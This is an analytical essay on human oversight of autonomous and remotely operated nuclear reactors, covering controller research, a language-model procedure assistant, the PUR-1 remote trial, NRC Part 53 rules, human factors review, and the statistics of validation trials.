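Oak Ridge's method could be extended to cover operators without much extra work. In both reports, Cetiner and Ramuhalli chose a finite state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Their example is a reactor with three groups of control rods, each of which can receive a command to stop, insert or withdraw.

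The aim was to prove that the start-up sequence is non-blocking and controllable. A sequence is non-blocking if its end can be reached from every state the system can get into. It is controllable if events that the controller cannot prevent never take the plant into a state the controller has no rules for.

The controller cannot prevent an operator from switching to manual. A simple model with three rod groups and three commands has nine combinations, and including whether control is automatic or manual makes 18. A designer could then check that the start-up can resume, or stop safely, wherever the operator interrupts it. This would catch a handover that leaves the software stuck, but it would not show whether the operator knew which step the start-up had reached, which was the hard part for the turbine operators at Oskarshamn.

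### Software that clicks through procedures

Two papers from Tsinghua University in Beijing take the opposite approach and begin with the control room screen. Both use simulators based on China's high-temperature gas-cooled reactors.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph*, built software that carries out written procedures by clicking through the same screens an operator uses. It stores a map of where each button is and which screen leads to which. To check one steam pressure, for example, it opens the flowchart menu, then the nuclear island system, then a particular diagram, and finally the reading. The map also shows which steps look simple on paper but take several clicks, which may be where people make mistakes.

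Six graduate students did the same tasks as the software by hand, with a prize for the fastest. The software was faster throughout (p < 0.001). All 29 steps in the test involved checking a reading and none involved changing the plant, so the result mainly shows that software can navigate menus quickly. The students were there to compare speed and did not supervise the software.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest that visible clicking would make the software more credible and help operators trust it. They did not test this, and Halden's less encouraging result with displays of a procedure agent is a reason to test it. The researchers could have a student supervise the software while it opens the wrong reading once, and record whether the student notices.

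The experiment does give some reason for caution about calculated error rates. The six students made two errors on one check, for which a standard method gave an error probability of 0.82%. If each student did that check once, the chance of two or more errors at that rate is about 1 in 1,000. But the researchers picked this check because of the errors, and with 29 checks to choose from, the chance of at least one result this unlikely is closer to 3%. The students were also racing for a prize, which may have made them more careless than the calculation assumed.

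### An agent that estimates the operator's workload

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around the operator. It uses language models to help reactor operators follow procedures. A simulated operator runs in the background and estimates the real operator's workload and how long they will need, while another component estimates the chance of a mistake. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help with minor screen navigation. When the risk is high, it can only suggest an action, with an explanation, and the operator has to approve it.

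This is a much more specific account of the operator's authority than either Oak Ridge report gives, but the gate depends on several uncertain numbers. One is the spread in response times, which Xiao and colleagues assume to be lognormal with σ = 0.28, following guidance from the US regulator. In the earlier feedwater example, replacing σ = 0.6 with 0.28 would cut the share of crews that are too slow from about 6% to about 0.05%. If 0.28 is too low for a particular crew, the gate could classify a risky situation as safe.

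A gate that relied on an operator's average workload score could also miss that the operator was at their limit. For one of three operators, the model predicted the maximum score of 100 for mental demand, time pressure and effort, but the overall workload was only 55.83 because the average included low scores for physical demand and frustration.

The language model can take up to about 150 seconds to estimate the chance of a mistake. That is acceptable when a crew has 20 minutes, but too slow for a fault that develops in one minute. The researchers plan to make the model respond faster.

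There is little evidence from people. The paper first describes three graduate students but later refers to six participants. Six is more consistent with the recordings, which total about three hours, too long for three people in sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. The AutoGraph experiment also had six students, sessions of the same length and about three hours of recordings, so the two papers may share some data.

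The students' times and workload ratings agreed well with the simulated operator's. This supports the model of the operator but does not show that the agent helps anyone. To test that, researchers would have to compare people working with and without the agent, and include some bad suggestions. Requiring approval adds little protection if operators accept bad suggestions, as some of the Berlin students did.

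### What four papers can show

| Work | Operator's role | Interface | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetiner and Ramuhalli, demonstration reactor | Defined in outline; operator's commands prevail | No section on it | No section on it |
| Ramuhalli and Cetiner, microreactors | Required, with examples at four degrees of automation | No section on it | No section on it |
| Xiao and colleagues, AutoGraph | Not developed; minimal input | Existing screens, which the software operates | Six students, as a speed comparison |
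| Xiao and colleagues, NuHF-Claw | Approves actions when risk is high | Suggestions with explanations | Three or six students, to check the model |

None of the four papers tested a controller or agent with licensed operators supervising it. But they are a chosen sample from two research groups, so they can't show how common such tests are in the field. Even in a random sample of four, finding no such tests would be compatible with up to about half of all such papers including one (95% confidence). All four papers are about reactors, so they also provide no evidence about power grids.

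To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw about a hundred papers at random and have two people classify each one independently. They would also have to decide which papers count, because a claim that an agent keeps the operator in charge needs to be tested with people, but a faster valve controller does not necessarily.

The sample is more useful for showing what kind of gap exists. The three most detailed treatments of autonomy all discuss the operator's authority, and the Oak Ridge reports explain the out-of-the-loop problem or the need for explainable decisions quite well. But these projects stop before anyone finds out whether the proposed arrangement works for the operator.

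### Moving a control rod from Idaho

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced a field trial on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). Researchers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power in real time through a cloud service in Virginia.

PUR-1 is a low-risk place for such a test. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), it has three control rods, is cooled by natural circulation, and was the first US reactor licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls. The team sent movement instructions to an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. They first used an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

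The reactor's own safety systems could still override the remote commands, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand during the adjustments. The announcement does not name the people who could have stopped the remote commands or explain how they would have done it. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls, so someone at Purdue could presumably have stepped in. The published results cover the reactor's power but not what that person understood, how often they checked, or how quickly they could have taken over.

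The trial therefore shows that a remote controller can make small adjustments to a real reactor. It didn't test whether one person could supervise such a controller, let alone several. This was a missed opportunity, because mistakes at a low-power reactor do little harm. The team could make the remote controller drift slowly within safe limits and time how long the operator takes to notice. They could also cut the link without warning and ask staff in Idaho and Indiana who was in control, which would provide some data on Morrow and Hughes Green's worry about unclear authority in remote teams.

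### What American plants use AI for

Commercial plants are adopting AI quickly, mostly for paperwork. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and most had accepted. Staff use it to search large collections of records, prepare documents for the government and find out how colleagues solved earlier problems.

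One such assistant, NIVA, became available to all US reactors in August after a pilot at a Constellation Energy plant. Its developer, Atomic Canyon, started by downloading 53 million pages of public data from the nuclear regulator. Trey Lauderdale, the company's chief executive, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time. Atomic Canyon has an obvious reason to say this because it sells document software to cautious customers, but his view matches what the plants are buying.

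The US Department of Energy has tried AI on licensing documents too. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Someone still has to check the application, which would take one reader about 17 hours at five minutes a page, so checking could easily become the larger part of the work.

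These uses do not change the control room's main job, but future ones may. Nuclearn (2026), another AI supplier, announced in August that it would work with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear plants. Instructors would be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language and get a summary of how the trainees did. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators, as well as tools that flag early signs of equipment trouble.

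Decision support raises the same questions as the aids in the Berlin experiments, even if it never controls equipment. An assistant that names the wrong fault can mislead a crew as badly as a controller that acts on the same wrong diagnosis. The simulators could at least make testing easier. If instructors can write scenarios quickly, they could include some in which the assistant is wrong and run them with crews already coming in for training.

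### Surveys of specialists and planned designs

Interviewing experts is another way to check whether research has neglected operators. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, a 2020 report, combined a large literature survey with expert interviews. It examined the safety functions operators have traditionally performed and whether licensing rules suit plants with fewer staff, and it recommended a way for regulators to review the effects of smaller crews.

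Listing what operators used to do is a sensible way to find what a new design might omit. An operator who goes to a pump to take a reading may also notice an odd smell, and a design that replaces only the reading would miss the smell. Interviews are a good way to uncover such informal work, but they are unreliable for judging its importance because experts from existing plants may overvalue habits that a very different reactor would not need.

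Idaho National Laboratory and the US nuclear regulator did a landscape analysis of planned autonomy, using public information about the reactors that companies intend to build. They wanted to find where the regulator may need new or updated guidance on human factors. They did not assess whether existing guidance is adequate, leaving that for later reports.

The regulator has to prepare before applications arrive, so public information is a reasonable starting point. But companies tend to publish what is finished or attractive to investors. If a company does not describe its control room, it may have neglected it, not yet worked on it, or kept it confidential. Public information is therefore more useful for identifying new kinds of operator work than for measuring how well companies have prepared for it.

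Specialists at the NRC and the Idaho laboratory have also begun to work out what changes when operators run a plant from outside the site. This work and the regulator's review of function allocation both address the operator's side of autonomous reactors. But much of the work on operators appears in separate reports by human factors specialists, and the controller papers contain little of it.

### Why the operator's side gets less work

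Experiments on people take more time and money than running software. For AutoGraph, a session of 20 to 40 minutes took nearly eight hours to process by hand, because the researchers had to line up the clicks, screen recordings and video. Licensed crews also cost far more than graduate students, while the software could repeat its part of the experiment overnight.

Cost also affects what developers want from autonomy. Ramuhalli and Cetiner explain that small reactors lack the economies of scale of large ones, so staffing costs more per unit of power. In Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, Stylianos Chatzidakis, who helps run PUR-1, describes the savings if remote staff could monitor several reactors at once.

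By a rough calculation, supervising several reactors from one remote centre would require far fewer operators. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and training. Ten reactors with two posts each would need 84 people. A remote centre for the same ten reactors would need two posts and about 8 people if one person could supervise five reactors, or five posts and 21 people if one person could supervise only two.

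The second centre needs two and a half times as many people as the first, and only tests with operators can show which one is safe. An investor may see no urgent need to find out which figure is right, because the saving is large either way. But developers who use lower staffing to justify autonomy are already making an assumption about how many operators a centre needs to run safely.

Late involvement is another plausible explanation. *Human factors for advanced reactors* argues that developers can move fastest by copying how existing plants operate, and that trying something new late in the design can delay development and licensing. The Oak Ridge demonstration reactor was still changing when Cetiner and Ramuhalli wrote their framework, so nobody could have drawn its final displays. The unfinished design is only a partial explanation, though, since they wrote six pages on sensors for the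 same reactor.

The separation between disciplines fits the evidence better. Idaho National Laboratory helped run the PUR-1 trial and also studies the human factors of planned reactors, yet the trial's announcement includes no human factors results. Control engineers and human factors specialists have different training and publish different kinds of results, so each group can reasonably expect the other to study how operators work with autonomous controllers.

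Some operators go on to develop controllers. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles Lauren Fortier, who supervised reactor operations on a US aircraft carrier before developing a supervisory control system at MIT. One of her difficulties was adapting operations written for people to include machines as well. Someone with her experience is likely to notice when a procedure depends on operator judgement that isn't written down. But one career is not evidence that such backgrounds produce better designs. Nobody seems to have asked researchers who publish controller papers why they did not test operators, and a short survey would be more informative than further guesses.

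### Designs that need less from operators

Developers can reply that the interaction between operators and controllers matters less in some reactors, such as the Oak Ridge demonstration reactor. If its autonomous controller does nothing during a disturbance, a separate protection system shuts the reactor down and starts removing the remaining heat. Interlocks then stop the controller from interfering. A confused operator might cause a needless shutdown, but would have to defeat several other protections to cause a serious accident.

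This is a strong argument about *safety*, at least where physical processes or independent equipment actually provide the protection. Regulators have accepted some reactors whose safety does not rely on operators, and requiring the same interface tests for these as for a plant that needs quick human action would waste money.

The argument is much weaker when the goal is to keep the power on. Developers want to sell microreactors to remote communities with no grid connection, where a shutdown could leave people without electricity or heat. Ramuhalli and Cetiner think these reactors must run at high capacity to compete on cost. They also expect frequent changes in demand to wear equipment and cause more upsets than large plants have. With more upsets, someone must more often work out what the controller did and decide whether to restart the reactor.

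The phrase "no operator" can also mean that the work has moved to people elsewhere. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) describes microreactors with "little to no on-site staff", which could still have staff off site. Cetiner and Ramuhalli thought that eliminating staff completely was unlikely, and noted that US rules still required licensed operators. Remote operators have fewer ways to check a strange reading because they cannot walk over to inspect a pump.

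Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish operators who intervene from those who only have a shutdown switch, and this distinction therefore also helps determine how much testing a design needs. If a remote operator has to diagnose the fault, decide on a restart and send the right technician with the right part, the owner should test those tasks before promising a small staff, even if the reactor would stay safe unattended.

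## Design reviews and validation before a plant is licensed

A developer who wants to run a reactor with a small or remote staff must persuade a regulator that those people can do the job. The NRC reviews a developer's human factors work using a guide called NUREG-0711, whose current version dates from 2012. A companion, NUREG-0700, gives detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls, and is now in its fourth revision, according to Morrow and Hughes Green. NUREG-0711 is mostly about process. It divides the work into twelve activities, and the reviewer checks how the developer carried out each one.

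### One lost data link, twelve activities

In an invented case, a 5-megawatt reactor supplies a mining town, and an operator 400 kilometres away supervises it and four others like it. One evening the data link fails just after the operator has sent a command to reduce power from 100% to 60%. The reactor's controller holds the last power level it accepted for 30 minutes, then starts to lower power. If the link is still down after two hours, the controller shuts the reactor down, and natural circulation removes the remaining heat. A technician lives 40 minutes from the site.

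| Activity | What it would produce for the lost link |
|---|---|
| Programme management | An engineer who owns the problem, and a list of open issues |
| Operating experience review | Lessons from lost links on drones, pipelines and power grids |
| Functional analysis and allocation | Cooling assigned to natural circulation, shutdown to a timer, restart to people |
| Task analysis | Each task during the outage, with the information and time it needs |
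| Staffing and qualifications | The number of reactors one operator can supervise when several links fail together |
| Treatment of important human actions | A list of the actions that the safety case relies on, ideally empty |
| Interface design | A screen that shows how old each reading is and what became of the last command |
| Procedures | Who calls the technician, and who is in charge when the link returns |
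| Training | Practice outages, some of them in the middle of a power change |
| Verification and validation | Simulator trials in which crews lose the link |
| Design implementation | A check that the installed link, timer and phone lines match the tested ones |
| Performance monitoring | A record of every real outage and how the operator dealt with it |

Nuclear operating experience will not help much here. The precedent that Idaho National Laboratory cites is a system that sends live plant data to the NRC's operations centre during an emergency but allows no control. Hugo, Gertman and Joe (2014), in *A Framework for Human Performance Criteria for Advanced Reactor Operational Concepts*, expected advanced reactors to combine advanced digital controls, automation and passive components in new configurations. The records of older plants will contain little evidence about such combinations,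 so the developer has to use lessons from elsewhere. The Ohio control room in 2003 is a useful example. Its screens looked the same when the alarm program had failed as when there were no alarms, which is why frozen readings must look different from steady ones.

Task analysis identifies what the operator has to perceive, decide and do. In this case, it shows that the operator does not know whether the last command arrived, so the reactor may be at 60% or at 100%. An acknowledgement from the reactor would help, but it can get lost too, as can any reply to it, so extra messages never remove the doubt completely. The designer therefore has to make both outcomes safe and have the screen show "sent, not confirmed" instead of showing 60% as if it were confirmed.

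The wording of the command also matters, because a careful operator may send it again when the link comes back. Repeating "go to 60%" does no harm, but if "reduce by 40 points" did arrive the first time, repeating it drops the reactor to 20% and the town loses most of its electricity.

The staffing analysis depends on the same task list. Suppose it takes six minutes to call a local technician and log an outage. If one network company serves all five sites and its equipment fails, the operator finishes the fifth call after 30 minutes, just as the controllers begin to lower power. With eight reactors, three sites would still be waiting for a call at that point. Someone who set staffing from the average workload would miss this problem, because no links fail on an average evening.

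### Where cognitive work analysis helps

Task analysis can cover only events that somebody has thought of. Cognitive work analysis starts from what stays true in any event: what the plant is for, which physical laws it obeys, which functions it needs and which equipment provides them. Later stages cover the decisions people face, the strategies open to them, how they could share the work and what skills that takes. The ecological displays tested at Halden come from the same school of thought.

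For the lost link, the analyst would trace the energy from the reactor's heat, through the turbine that turns some of it into electricity, to the town. The town's utility has its own meter, on its own network. The operator could phone the utility to learn whether the plant is delivering about 5 megawatts or about 3, and so whether the command arrived. A task list built around the reactor's instruments could easily leave out this call, because the meter is not one of them.

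A Department of Energy project list includes an Idaho study that uses a work domain analysis of an earlier sodium-cooled reactor as a baseline for new small ones. The older plant is a sensible baseline because the physics still applies, even where the control room has changed. But work domain analysis cannot replace task analysis, because it does not show how long a phone call takes or how many operators a centre needs.

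### What Part 53 requires

The NRC affirmed a new licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 53, on 25 March 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that developers may choose it over the two older routes, and that it makes probabilistic risk assessment much more central. This assessment estimates how often each chain of failures would occur and how bad the consequences would be.

eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a plant's design to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles" wherever people support safety or emergency functions. The rule does not list those principles, so in practice developers and reviewers will turn to guidance such as NUREG-0700.

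Other clauses are more concrete, and some seem to reflect lessons from Three Mile Island. The control room must show directly whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. It must also show trends, warn when a limit is near, and indicate automatically which safety systems are bypassed. The developer must submit a concept of operations, a staffing plan, and a description of how each safety function is assigned to people, machines or physics. Someone with an engineering degree or licence who knows the plant must be available to the crew for situations that procedures and training do not cover.

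One clause requires that licensed operators be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location". A remote operator loses that ability when the link fails, and in the example the reactor would run for up to two hours without it. The developer could have the reactor shut down as soon as the link drops, but then every network fault would black out the town. A separate satellite channel that carries only the shutdown command looks better, with an immediate automatic shutdown if that channel also fails. Putting a licensed operator on site would also solve the problem, but the developer would lose the savings that made remote operation attractive.

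### Plants that need their operators and plants that do not

Part 53 sorts plants into two classes by whether operators may have to act to limit the harm from an accident. Plants where they may have to act are *interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities*, and the rest are *self-reliant-mitigation facilities*.

eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* gives five criteria for the self-reliant class. The plant must meet its safety limits without credited human action. The risk assessment has to show this, and so does the allocation of functions. No important human action may be needed to provide adequate defence in depth. And the safety features must be ones that no credible human error can disable, and that do not need manual operation when equipment fails.

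| | Interaction-dependent | Self-reliant |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| What the staffing plan must show | That numbers and qualifications are sufficient, backed by human factors analysis | That someone monitors the fuelled reactors continually and is always responsible for them |
| Extra capabilities | None beyond the common list | Receive plant data, dispatch staff promptly, carry out emergency duties |
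| Immediate shutdown from the operator's location | Required | Required |

The criterion about human error is the hardest to meet. A plant whose natural circulation depends on a valve that someone could leave closed would not qualify unless the designer had guarded against this mistake, for example with an interlock that blocks start-up until the valve is open. In 2025 slides for developers, the NRC similarly listed training, maintenance and manufacturing among the human activities that still need evaluation.

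The reactor in the example might well qualify as self-reliant, since it cools itself even when nobody is monitoring it. Its developer would then not have to do the human factors analysis of staffing numbers that the other class requires. This is reasonable for safety, because a confused operator could not do much harm. But it also gives developers a strong incentive to claim self-reliance, and that claim depends heavily on a risk assessment that can only include the errors its analysts thought of.

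The NRC's July 2026 proposal would amend Part 53, among other parts, according to Power Magazine. The agency's chairman expected the commissioners to take up a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. HFES supports Part 53 but wants the existing human factors regulations kept as a minimum.

### How deep the review goes

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 with large water-cooled reactors in mind. According to the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), applying it to a microreactor without substantial changes could require more than the risk justifies and still miss what is new about the design. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues laid the technical groundwork in *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors* (2021). They studied eight small reactors of four types and found five issues that existing review methods covered only in part: which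 human actions are important, autonomous operation, staffing, interfaces for the reactor and the systems connected to it, and remote operation.

In the new process, the reviewer makes a separate plan for each application. *Targeting* means choosing the parts of the design that deserve attention, which in the example would surely include the lost link. *Screening* means choosing the activities to examine for each target, perhaps task analysis, interface design and validation. *Grading* means choosing the criteria for judging those activities. The criteria can come from outside the NRC, so a reviewer could use a standard for remotely piloted aircraft if it dealt with lost links better. O'Hara and colleagues describe the older guidance as resource material, which the reviewer may leave out where it does not apply.

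This puts effort where it is most useful, provided the reviewer can tell in advance where that is. A reviewer who was satisfied that the reactor shuts itself down might screen out the task analysis, and then nobody at the NRC would find the command that takes effect twice. Two reviewers could also write quite different review plans for the same plant. Morrow and Hughes Green stress that a lighter review does not excuse developers from doing human factors work throughout the design. That is good advice, but a developer short of money may do less of the work that the regulator does not plan to review.

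### Remote and autonomous operation

In 2026 the NRC published research letters on remote operation (13 April) and autonomous operation (1 May). According to the NRC's list, the first offers a technical basis and "recommendations for guidance", while the second describes the topic and assesses what technical basis the agency still needs. Guidance on remote operation is therefore at least one step closer than guidance on autonomous operation. A further letter, on function allocation, still had no publication date in late August.

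According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the April letter identifies the main human factors challenges of remote operation, and the May letter defines autonomy and considers how more of it would change the guidance reviewers need. Much of the thinking on remote operation was already in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and other NRC and Idaho specialists. They define remote operation as command and control of a reactor from outside the site boundary, and distinguish it from remote monitoring, which is only watching plant data from outside. They then compare four arrangements.

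| Arrangement | Who controls the reactor | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| A: control room on site | Local crew | No effect on control |
| B: the same, with monitoring from elsewhere | Local crew | Local crew loses outside advice |
| C: remote centre, with a full control room on site | Remote crew | Local staff can take over |
| D: remote centre only | Remote crew | At most a small local panel, perhaps with nobody there to use it |

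The last column applies their scheme to the worked example, which is a case of D. B and C can be hard to tell apart. If a supervisor at the monitoring centre tells the local crew to raise power, the centre is arguably in command although it has no controls. Unlike their scheme, *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors* counts monitoring as a form of remote operation. So a developer who claims experience of "remote operation" may mean only that engineers at head office could see the readings.

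The same paper defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve a goal without direct human action, and automation as one kind of equipment that provides it. Passive cooling can also provide autonomy. The NRC (2025) sets a higher standard for an autonomous *plant*, which would generally have to operate, perform its safety functions and compensate for failures without a human operator, even with little or no communication. The reactor in the example meets the safety requirement but not the operating one, because it shuts down after two hours.

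Hughes Green and colleagues expect the interface guidelines in NUREG-0700 to be sufficient in many cases. They see more open questions about the operators' work than about the displays. Remote air traffic control and shipping have had serious workload problems when one person handled several places at once. An operator responsible for several reactors may also confuse one with another. In arrangement C, small differences in colours or terms between the remote and local displays could mislead the person taking over about the plant, so they call for consistent interfaces and a reliable way to verify who has control. They also repeat an earlier NRC ground rule that designers should plan voice and data links early.

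### Integrated system validation

Near the end of the process, trained crews run the finished design in a realistic simulator. Under NUREG-0711, the developer chooses scenarios that sample normal operation, equipment failures, accidents and the tasks most likely to go wrong. The guide warns against filling the test with scenarios that are easy to run, sure to succeed or taken from textbooks. Participants should resemble the plant's future crews. The guide excludes people who designed the system or took part in earlier evaluations, and it advises against picking the best crews. Participants train until their performance stops improving.

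A good scenario for the remote centre would contain more than a dead link. The link could fail during the power change. Ten minutes later, one of the other four reactors could raise a genuine pump alarm. After 25 minutes the link returns and shows the first reactor at 100%, because the command never arrived. The testers would set their criteria beforehand, for example like this:

| Measure | Criterion | Basis |
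|---|---|---|
| Plant | Coolant temperature stays within limits at all five reactors | Safety analysis |
| Task | Operator calls the technician within 10 minutes | Task analysis |
| Commands | None goes to the wrong reactor | Task analysis |
| Awareness | When the simulation pauses, the operator can name the readings that are out of date | Expert judgement |
| Workload | Ratings no higher than in an existing control centre | Comparison with another system |

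Some measures, such as coolant temperature, determine whether the design passes, and others help explain the result. Workload ratings usually belong in the second group, since a crew can feel busy and still do everything right. If a crew misses a pass criterion, the developer has to find out why and correct the problem before the design is acceptable.

### NuScale's twelve modules

NuScale Power, an American developer, designed a plant in which operators run up to 12 small reactor modules from one control room. The NRC's staffing rules did not cover more than two reactors in one control room, so NuScale had to justify its own proposal of six licensed operators. It tested that crew size on a simulator during design, using simultaneous events on several modules to increase the crew's workload, and later ran an integrated system validation. The NRC accepted the proposal. In 2021, after more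 trials, it accepted three licensed operators for the same 12 modules, without the separate technical advisor that older plants have on each shift.

Each operator thus went from two modules to four. The regulator could accept this largely because of the reactor, as well as the crews. The modules shut down and cool themselves, so NuScale's safety analysis relies on no operator action in the accidents the plant is designed for. A crew of three that fell behind would be much more likely to lose output or miss a notification than to damage a core.

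The result is good evidence that a few people can supervise many self-cooling modules from a well-designed control room. It provides little evidence about plants whose crews have to act quickly, and none about remote operation, because NuScale's operators would be on site. *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) lists reduced staffing, remote personnel and central management of several facilities among the challenges of small reactors. NuScale's trials dealt with reduced staffing but not the other two.

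### What 24 successful trials can show

Suppose a validation puts three crews through eight scenarios each, and all 24 trials succeed. If the true chance of failure in a trial is p, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)^24. The highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

A design that fails in about 12% of trials would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Showing that a design fails less often than that takes many more trials.

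| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in 24 raises the limit to about 18%.

Even the 12% limit is optimistic, because it treats all the trials as independent when eight of them come from the same crew. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same crew, 24 trials carry about as much information as 24 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 10 independent ones, and the limit rises to 26%. The scenarios also differ, so only three of the trials might involve a lost link, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that scenario.

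Developers have good replies to this. A pass or fail result leaves out most of what happened in a trial. Three crews that call the technician after two minutes, when ten are allowed, are more reassuring than three that barely meet the limit. NUREG-0711 also calls for some margin, on the grounds that real performance will vary more than test performance. Validation adds to the analysis, the earlier tests and the plant's own protections, so nobody has to rely on 24 trials alone.

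How much a 12% failure rate matters also depends on how often the event happens. For an accident expected once in 1,000 reactor-years, it would mean one mishandled accident about every 8,500 reactor-years. But if each of ten remote reactors loses its link five times a year, it means six mishandled outages a year. When events are this frequent, normal operation also provides evidence of how well operators handle them. Those ten reactors would have 59 outages in about 14 months, and if operators handled all of them well, the owner could lower the limit to 5% without another simulator trial. Monitoring after start-up is therefore much more valuable than its place as the last of the twelve activities suggests.

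### Objections to validation

The most common complaint is that validation comes too late. By the time crews can test a finished control room, the developer has paid for the building and promised investors a staffing level, so a bad result is more likely to lead to a new procedure or extra training than to a different design. The NRC wants to start earlier. Its 2026 guidance encourages contact with developers before they apply, and Morrow and Hughes Green want the concept of operations defined at the outset. NuScale's early staffing trials are a good model because they tested the riskiest assumption while the company could still change it.

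Another objection is that the developer writes the scenarios and knows which faults the displays handle well. NUREG-0711's warning against textbook accidents helps, but the developer still chooses the scenarios, and the crews expect something to go wrong. The regulator could withhold a few scenarios of its own until the day of the test. For the remote centre, a good one would be a partial link failure in which readings keep arriving but are ten minutes old, or commands get through but replies do not.

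The vendor also trains the test crews, which could make them unusually well prepared. This is hard to avoid for a new design, since nobody else knows the plant, and it may match how operating crews will be trained. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists centralised and vendor-provided training among the arrangements the agency expects to have to consider. However, the test crews learn from the system's builders shortly before the trial. Crews hired five years later may have different instructors, and may not have seen a lost link since their last refresher.

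Validation cannot include an event that nobody has imagined. For self-reliant plants, the regulator holds that safety does not depend on how the crew responds to such an event, provided the analysts were right about the physics and about human error. For other plants, evidence from real reactors may provide part of the answer. Oncken and Eggers, in *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (April 2026), assessed whether a small reactor under construction in Idaho would suit remote operation. GE Vernova Hitachi, a reactor supplier, plans to propose a demonstration there. A rule that the NRC finalised in October lets developers use data from federal demonstration reactors in a commercial application, as long as they identify the differences that could affect safety (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

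As at PUR-1, the team would learn little about the operators from a year of smooth running unless it also cut the link without warning. The differences that the developer has to report should include differences in staffing, because an engineer who helped design the remote centre and watches one reactor is a poor stand-in for a shift operator who watches five.
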